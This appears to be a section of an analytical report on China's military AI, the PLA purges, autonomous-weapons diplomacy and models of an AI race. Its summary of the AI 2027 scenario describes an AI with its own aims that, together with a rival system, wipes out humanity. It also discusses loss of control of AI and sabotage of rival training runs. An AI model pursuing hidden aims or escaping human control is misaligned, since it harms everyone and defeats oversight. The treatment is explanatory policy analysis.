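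They also expect autonomous aircraft, vehicles and boats to replace many soldiers. The Decoder reports that underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets drew the most attention at the Beijing parade of September 2025. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes a "command brain", an AI that directs a whole campaign, as a more distant prospect because of unreliable systems, poor data and political risk.

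### What officers and engineers doubt

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET report, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and looks closely at 59 that discuss obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12.

Most of these writers thought the United States was ahead. Many complained that nobody could explain why AI systems reached their conclusions, and some feared that people could not fully control them. One warned against using such systems in nuclear command or early warning. Others thought that unreliable weapons might start or widen a war between great powers, hit civilians or fire on their own side. China lacks recent combat data, and naval academy researchers wrote that some military records existed only on paper.

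Censorship makes these doubts more credible, since an officer gains little by publishing criticism of the PLA's technology. But Bresnick makes no claim about the writers' influence, and he chose the 59 articles because they mentioned problems. The articles also predate ChatGPT's effect on the field. Most of the writers still wanted China to build these weapons because they saw them as its best chance of beating a stronger opponent.

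In 2026 the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, raised this worry too, warning about AI that flatters its users, according to the South China Morning Post. A commander who already favoured an attack might ask such a system for advice and receive a confident case for attacking.

### What the PLA is buying

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find requests related to AI, then checked a large subset by hand against the Chinese text.

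The PLA asked for software to track ships and submarines, counter satellites, create and detect deepfakes, and search foreign networks for weaknesses. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for programs to predict unrest or political crises from the world's news and social media. The emphasis on finding American ships and countering American satellites suggests that the PLA is preparing for a war in the western Pacific. A military that planned to control distant countries would need these tools too, but it would also need foreign bases and large occupation forces, which software cannot provide.

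Most of the contracts were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons, but they could not see classified purchases and do not know which systems worked. An earlier CSET study of 338 organisations that supplied AI to the PLA found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership.

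DeepSeek's models have become popular with military buyers. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from six months of 2025 that requested tools based on them. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, said it could not verify all of these documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also describes PLA requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek. The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because their weights are public, so the requests are weak evidence that DeepSeek's founders want to arm China.

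Chinese military researchers like DeepSeek's models because they need less computing power and run on Chinese chips, so a drone could carry a small version and keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. But researchers testing one of the models found that it sometimes produced unstable or dangerous tactical plans, including overly aggressive choices of target. Cheung and Lau also report that the tests were small and that the results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network. Chinese engineers found these faults themselves, which is reassuring, but the PLA continued to buy the models.

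The United States has acted similarly. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In early 2026 it clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Obedience, distrust and the purges

The Party demands that the PLA obey it absolutely, and Chinese military publications consistently say that human commanders must make the final decision. A weapon that chose its own targets would make decisions that no Party member had approved. But the Party also distrusts its officers' competence and honesty. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust makes the PLA particularly interested in software that helps commanders decide.

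The purges show that the distrust is deep. In July 2023 Xi began removing the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. American intelligence later reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly. In January 2026 the authorities began investigating Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. One official charge, which Marine Corps University quotes, was "trampling on" the system that gives Xi, as the commission's chairman, the final say.

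The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career investigating other officers. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that in October the Party promoted Zhang to the Politburo, which had no military members left. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) cites a CSIS count of more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026. By August, officers in acting or unconfirmed roles seemed to hold many senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

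Analysts disagree about Xi's reasons. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) compares the careers of 43 officers purged between 2023 and 2025. Many had worked with He Weidong, a fallen vice-chairman of the commission, but most had no career link to either him or Miao Hua, the supposed leaders of a faction. Until June 2024, almost all those removed came from the Rocket Force or the equipment department. After that, 21 of 25 came from elsewhere, and many were commanders responsible for preparing their forces for war. Wuthnow concludes that Xi mainly wants a military fit to fight by 2027, but thinks the purges have probably set back that goal.

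The political scientist Guoguang Wu instead sees a "Stalin logic", in which a ruler keeps removing subordinates because any of them might become a threat. Wuthnow accepts that this logic fits the case of Zhang Youxia best. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders (2026) treats the January removals as a question of how much independence Xi will allow the army in military matters.

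An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, calls the purges and military AI "two expressions of a single problem". Its author argues that Xi doubts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for their weaknesses. This is plausible, but the PLA's interest in AI began years before the purges, and the American military wants many of the same tools without having had a comparable purge. The purges are better evidence of how Xi would want AI to work than of why the PLA wants it. He would probably prefer software that lets Beijing watch and direct every unit to autonomous weapons. CSBA, a Washington defence institute, expects the PLA's AI-enabled command to be highly centralised and therefore vulnerable to attack.

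That preference may not survive a war. If an enemy cuts the links to Beijing, a drone must either stop or continue on its own, and a commander under fire will want it to continue. Human officers could decide instead, but the Party would have to trust them. The Jamestown Foundation warns that the purges have made officers more fearful and more inclined to obey blindly. An officer who wrongly overrules a computer will have to answer to Zhang Shengmin's investigators, so he may follow the computer even when he doubts it.

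For now, distrust has the opposite effect on nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make Xi less likely to hand warheads to the Rocket Force in peacetime. Their *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* very tentatively estimates that about 34 warheads are on missiles. But a force that launches on warning needs warheads on its missiles, so Xi would have to loosen his control over them to get the fastest response.

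### A ban that would ban almost nothing

In 2018 China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous ones. Its definition was so narrow, however, that the ban would cover hardly anything. A weapon had to have all of these features:

- It is lethal.
- It works without any human intervention or control from start to finish.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
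- It kills and injures indiscriminately.
- It learns and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

In 2022 China proposed calling weapons with these features "unacceptable" and allowing those that people could suspend at any time. Under this proposal, a swarm of drones that found and killed soldiers without human approval would be acceptable if people could recall it. China would give up almost nothing, because few generals would want a weapon that they could not recall and that might attack their own troops, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

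The definition addresses loss of control in the strict sense, but it assumes the off switch will work. Jamming might block the recall signal during a battle, and a swarm could do terrible damage in the minutes before anyone noticed a mistake.

The United States has also resisted a binding treaty. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that permits autonomous weapons. Both governments have become less willing to sign even voluntary texts.

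| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hague call for responsible military AI, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | In favour |
| Seoul "blueprint" on military AI, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Against |
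| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts is binding, so signing them would have been only a weak signal. Still, Xi insisted on human control with Biden in 2024 and with Trump in 2026, and China could have endorsed most of the texts without giving up much. It may not want to follow rules drafted by American allies, or may want to avoid limiting its future choices. China's caution is hard to treat as a sign of unusual ambition, since the United States has moved from supporting the UN resolution to opposing it.

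### Losing control in a war

China's leaders and officers do not want machines to start a war, and their doubts about unreliable systems are detailed enough to be credible. The danger comes from the conditions in which they would use AI. Probasco and colleagues warn that the PLA may come to rely on AI to interpret foreign news and military movements. If an American president sent ships towards Taiwan as a warning, the software might report this as preparation for an attack. People would still make every decision, so this would not be loss of control as safety researchers define it, but it could lead to a war that neither government wanted.

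Weapons that keep fighting after losing contact would come closer to the strict definition of loss of control. China's command system makes this less likely in peacetime, when Beijing can hold back both warheads and drones. In a war, jammed communications and frightened officers would weaken that protection. American commanders would also face jamming and be short of time, so an agreement on early warning and recall signals would help both countries even if neither trusted the other's aims.

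### Planning to dominate

The nuclear record is evidence against the idea that Beijing automatically seeks as much power as it can get. For at least twenty years, China had the money and material for a much larger arsenal but did not build one. During that time it relied on conventional forces and trade against its neighbours, most of which had no nuclear weapons.

China ended its long restraint over the size of its nuclear arsenal around 2020, apparently because it came to think that a small arsenal was no longer safe or useful enough. It might not show such long restraint with military AI. Mao and Deng thought that extra bombs added little once China could retaliate, but PLA writers describe AI as improving every sensor, weapon and decision, so they have no obvious point at which to stop. The PLA's plans and purchases are aimed at defeating American forces near China, above all in a war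 over Taiwan. Success there would let Beijing coerce its neighbours far more easily, whether or not the PLA has plans for more distant countries.

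## What a decisive lead would change: theory, scenarios and simulation games

Modern China has never held a large lead over every other country, so its record cannot directly show what it would do with one. Panickssery concedes this in an addendum to *China Derangement Syndrome*. He writes that a European in 1895 would have been wrong to dismiss American industrialisation on the grounds that the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent, since the Americans might soon be dismantling that European's empire or replacing his government. The United States went to war with Spain within three years, and by 1945 its troops occupied part of Germany.

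The European had better evidence than the size of the army. The United States had taken about half of Mexico's territory by 1848, and in July 1895 its secretary of state, Richard Olney, told Britain that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". Anyone who had looked at how Americans treated weaker neighbours would have been less surprised by what followed. By the same reasoning, China's conduct towards Taiwan and the Philippines is a better guide to how a stronger China would behave than its lack of distant bases.

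### Does power create ambition?

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer gives the best-known argument that great powers seek dominance largely regardless of their ideology or leaders. No world government protects states from one another, every great power can do the others serious harm, and none can be sure what the others will want in ten years. A state that wants only to survive therefore has good reason to become the strongest in its region and to stop others from doing the same elsewhere. Mearsheimer expects China to try to dominate Asia much as the United States dominated the Americas. He thinks oceans normally prevent any state from ruling the world, but makes an exception for one that could destroy its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. The lead in superintelligence that Aschenbrenner describes would give a state that ability.

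Power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in the 1950s, gives more weight to intentions than Mearsheimer's theory does. In Organski's theory, war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order draws level with the leading state. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and Organski's followers say this was because the Americans were broadly satisfied with the order Britain had built. So the dispute over whether China is a status quo power matters a great deal in Organski's theory and very little in Mearsheimer's. Organski's theory implies that war is less likely when one side has an enormous lead, but the weaker side could still be dominated, because it would probably give in without fighting.

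Neither theory is specifically about China. If great power makes any state ambitious, Beijing has as much reason to fear an American lead as Washington has to fear a Chinese one. Panickssery points out that some arguments for winning the AI race already imply that the United States might overthrow the Chinese government once it could. Showing that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one therefore requires evidence about the Party itself. The absence of elections and independent courts is probably the best such evidence, because voters and judges can sometimes stop a government from doing what its power allows.

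One of Panickssery's readers thinks that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world with almost no harm or risk to itself, "obviously they would do so". The nearest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union, and Stalin felt safe enough to blockade West Berlin in 1948. But the United States had only about 50 bombs that summer and its public was tired of war, so conquest would have required sacrifices and might have failed. The case shows that even an extraordinary weapon may not give its owner much control over a determined rival, but it doesn't show what a government would do if it could conquer without those sacrifices.

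### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

Experts disagree sharply about whether AI could ever give one country a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It distinguishes two kinds of lead. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others while nuclear deterrence still held, perhaps using a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure or a new generation of drones. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, for example by locating the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down whatever missiles the rival fired.

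TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that officials think the first country to reach AGI might find a way to knock an enemy's nuclear arsenal offline. James Fearon of Stanford disagrees in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the editors' summary, he argues that an attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at once and could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find another way to deliver a bomb. Fearon thinks even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

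To illustrate his point, suppose the United States has ten missile submarines at sea, and an AI-equipped China has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, China has only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten. Even with a 99% chance for each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one submarine survives, with up to 20 missiles aboard. But the chances might not be independent, because a new sensor that could find one submarine might find them all. This is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by a "transparent ocean".

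Even if Fearon is right, his argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. Taiwan, Vietnam and the Philippines have no nuclear weapons, and China could coerce them with subnuclear dominance alone if Washington decided that defending them was too dangerous. It therefore takes much less evidence to justify fears for Taiwan than fears for the United States, though people often speak of a "decisive" advantage in both cases.

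A lead would also have to last long enough to produce weapons, factories and trained units, while rivals tried to copy it, steal it or catch up. Governing a hostile country takes people as well, and the Party's main worries are at home. These constraints could weaken. If AI did the work of police and soldiers, occupation would require fewer people, and a leadership that felt safe at home would have more attention for other countries.

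### Why promises fail when power is about to shift

Beijing could try to calm such fears by promising to use a lead responsibly. Fearon explained in 1995 why such a promise is hard to believe even when it is sincere, a difficulty international relations scholars call the commitment problem.

In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each side 10. Today the older power would win with 70% probability, so it can expect 60 from fighting (70 minus the cost) and the rising power can expect 20. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35. In a few years, however, new technology will raise the rising power's chance of winning to 80%. It could then expect 70 from a war and would have no reason to settle for 35, while the older power could expect only 10 and would have to accept very bad terms. If the older power foresees this,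 it may prefer to fight now for 60. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other, because no one could enforce the split later.

A lead large enough to matter would free its holder from the pressure that had made its promises worth keeping. This is a problem for Xi's assurances that China will never seek hegemony, and it would be a problem for an American president's assurance to Xi. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the same weakness in a proposal for companies. Developers would pledge to give away much of any enormous profit from AI, which would reduce the reward for winning and therefore the temptation to skimp on safety. But the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce the pledge.

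Commitments work better if they take effect before power shifts. For example, two governments could share control of the largest data centres or let inspectors in while each could still punish the other for cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, doubt that ordinary arms control can make such commitments work, because civilian and military AI often look identical and inspectors would have to see each side's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to carry recognisable marks, such as distinct hardware.

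### Racing out of fear

A government can race without wanting to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states compete to preserve their relative power because they must protect themselves and can't count on help. Suppose Beijing would most like both countries to pause (worth 4 to it), then to lead alone (3), then for both to race (2), and would hate to pause while the Americans raced (0). Even a government with these cautious preferences does better by racing if it thinks the chance that the Americans are racing is more than one in three.

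If Beijing would rather lead alone than pause together, it will race whatever it believes about the Americans. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a game of this second type, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

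A government that fears falling behind and one that wants to dominate would both build data centres, hire engineers and talk about winning. A Chinese race would therefore be much weaker evidence of a wish to dominate than many American writers assume, and American racing is weak evidence of Washington's aims for the same reason. The fearful government would accept a pause that each side could verify, whereas the one seeking dominance would try to avoid it.

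Fear also changes how much danger a government will accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat, when the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Whether Xi would be as careful as Compton probably depends partly on how threatened he feels.

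### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how rivalry can make AI less safe even if nobody wants an accident. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

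A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.8 and China 0.6, both numbers are public, and enmity is 0.5. If the Americans choose a safety level of 0.4, their score, capability minus safety, is 0.4. To overtake them, China would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it. If it lets the Americans win, it gets half of 0.4, or 0.2. China therefore gains nothing by cutting further, and the Americans can stay at 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 1, the chance of disaster here would rise to 80%,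 and if it were 0.2, the chance would fall to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over every possible set of capabilities, for *n* teams and three levels of knowledge. In the formulas below, *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster when skill matters little | Chance of disaster when skill matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
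| Only its own capability | 1 − μn/((n+1)k), if μ < k | kⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) |

The first formula gives the safety level *s* at which a team's gain from trimming its safety slightly equals its loss. Trimming raises the team's chance of winning by the amount trimmed divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But trimming also adds risk, equal to the amount trimmed, to the one in *n* races that the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The following results come from putting numbers into the formulas.

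| Race | No knowledge | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer, as does a technology that depends more on skill than on risk-taking. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. To the surprise of Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when teams do not know even their own capability, because a team that cannot tell whether it is barely ahead has less reason to cut its safety precautions to the minimum. When teams do know their own capability, learning about the others can either raise or lower the danger, as the second and third rows show.

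The model supports the American case for a long lead in one respect, since a team far enough ahead can afford to be careful. If limits on chip sales widened the gap in the example from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the same limits convinced Beijing that Washington wanted to crush it, and enmity rose on both sides to 0.75, safety would fall back to 0.4. People who argue about chip controls often disagree about which effect is larger, and the model has no data to settle the question.

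The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, knows exactly how much risk that choice creates, and cannot talk to its rival. China differs from the United States only in capability. The model omits censorship, frightened engineers and a leader who never hears bad news, which could make a Chinese laboratory riskier than its managers believe.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that ignorance of rivals' capabilities makes anyone safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance. They race forever when the hazard is low and do not race at all when it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. This is easy to reconcile with Armstrong and colleagues' model, because their teams have no agreement to police, while governments that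 want to slow down together need to see whether the other is cheating. Sarah Kreps, writing in the RAND collection, also considers uncertainty the main danger and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players, suggests that a country that is behind may take the greatest risks. Players chose between safe and unsafe development. They tended to copy their opponent's last move, and those who were losing chose the unsafe option more often. This is a reason for concern because China is behind. But the players were not running governments, and Beijing has refused some Nvidia chips, as described in "Plans, spending and chips", which a country desperate to catch up would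 not do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear could also hold the race back. A rival close to superintelligence may soon threaten everyone, either by controlling the technology or by losing control of it. Other states would therefore disable the project before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

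A government could begin by spying on a laboratory's staff, then bribe an insider or hack the training process so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying a large data centre would take several extra years and still leave it exposed to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore criticise the Manhattan Project proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, since satellites would easily spot it and China would be unlikely to wait for it to finish. They want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

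Other governments have reasoned this way about China before. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling its nuclear programme, and in 1969 Soviet diplomats asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on it. Neither government attacked, and China got its bomb and its missiles. Sabotage was technically possible, but the risk of a wider war made it unattractive. China is far stronger today, so an American threat to bomb a data centre in Inner Mongolia might be even less credible.

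Beijing has some means of making such threats itself. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to parts of American infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to disrupt it in a crisis. The hackers might be able to use the same access to stop an AI training run by cutting its electricity. Americans would surely see the wrecking of an American AI project as aggression, but even a government that wanted only to avoid being dominated would have a reason to do it.

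MAIM has other weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that better security could make hacking and secret sabotage useless. Each side could then stop the other only with missiles, which would be extremely dangerous. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, recommends hardening and concealing AI facilities as one way to prevent attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want the opposite, an understanding that nobody will fortify them. Governments will probably follow Mueller, since few would leave their most valuable laboratories exposed.

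Outsiders would also have trouble telling when to act. Satellimages can't reveal a new training method, and destroying a data centre achieves little once copies of the finished model exist elsewhere. Mueller adds that leaders respond to what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right that no AI can disarm a nuclear power, a president who thought China was about to do so might still attack.

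### How scenarios and games portray Beijing

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is the most widely read scenario of an AI race. They meant it as a prediction, not a recommendation, and admitted that much of it was guesswork. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, Beijing recognises AI's importance in early 2027, steals the parameters of the best American model and stays nearly level with the United States, which gives Washington a reason to continue the race.

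The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading American company does not slow down, its AI turns out to have its own aims, and the American and Chinese systems together wipe out humanity. In the other, the Americans slow down in time to build a safer AI, and an AI-assisted coup later ends the Party's rule. Beijing does not dominate the world in either ending. China matters mainly as a close rival that makes Americans afraid to stop. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose to include the theft and the near-parity, without which Washington would have had much less reason to hurry. Many early Chinese accounts of the scenario discussed its technical forecasts but left out the race, so they offer little help in judging how Beijing understands it.

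"Intelligence Rising" is a tabletop game that researchers have used with policymakers and technologists. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and try to gain from AI without causing a catastrophe. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years recall that races tended to destabilise the world, that teams often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that weak computer security repeatedly changed the outcome. The rules assume that AI can become transformative within the game and that it develops along a path the designers chose. If a team playing Beijing breaks an agreement, that reflects what the players think Xi would do, or what they would do in his place.

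RAND's exercises are about how the US government would cope. Rich Girven of RAND reports that in about a year his team ran 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots". In this scenario, US intelligence agencies report that the Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

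The players advise the American president, and nobody plays the Chinese government. They disagreed mainly about what AGI would do for whoever got it first. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted tougher measures, even at some risk to stability between the two countries. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with China. The exercise is useful evidence about how American advisers might react to a Chinese crash programme, but it cannot show that China would start one, because the designers made the programme a premise of the game. The sum in the scenario is also well above what the three biggest Chinese spenders together seem to be investing in 2026.

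Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, used a similar format for four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which players act as the president's most senior security advisers. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) lists eight possible worlds, and China does not come out ahead in all of them. In one, many groups develop AGI and American rivals, especially China, gain power. In another, a few developers dominate and the United States pulls ahead. Who benefits depends on how widely the technology spreads, which is assumed at the start for each world.

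CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two congressional committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That should make its hacking realistic, but it gives the agent few examples of Beijing considering an attack and deciding against it. *Red Kraken* also says that China had just declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race, after Xi's Shanghai speech, but Xi announced no such aim in that speech.

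Simulation games could be more informative about Beijing if retired Chinese officials or scholars played the Chinese side, and if the designers varied China's aims without telling the American team. The designers could then measure how often the Americans mistook a cautious China for an ambitious one. The results would still only show how a few people acted over an afternoon, without Xi's information, his fears or the officers he distrusts.
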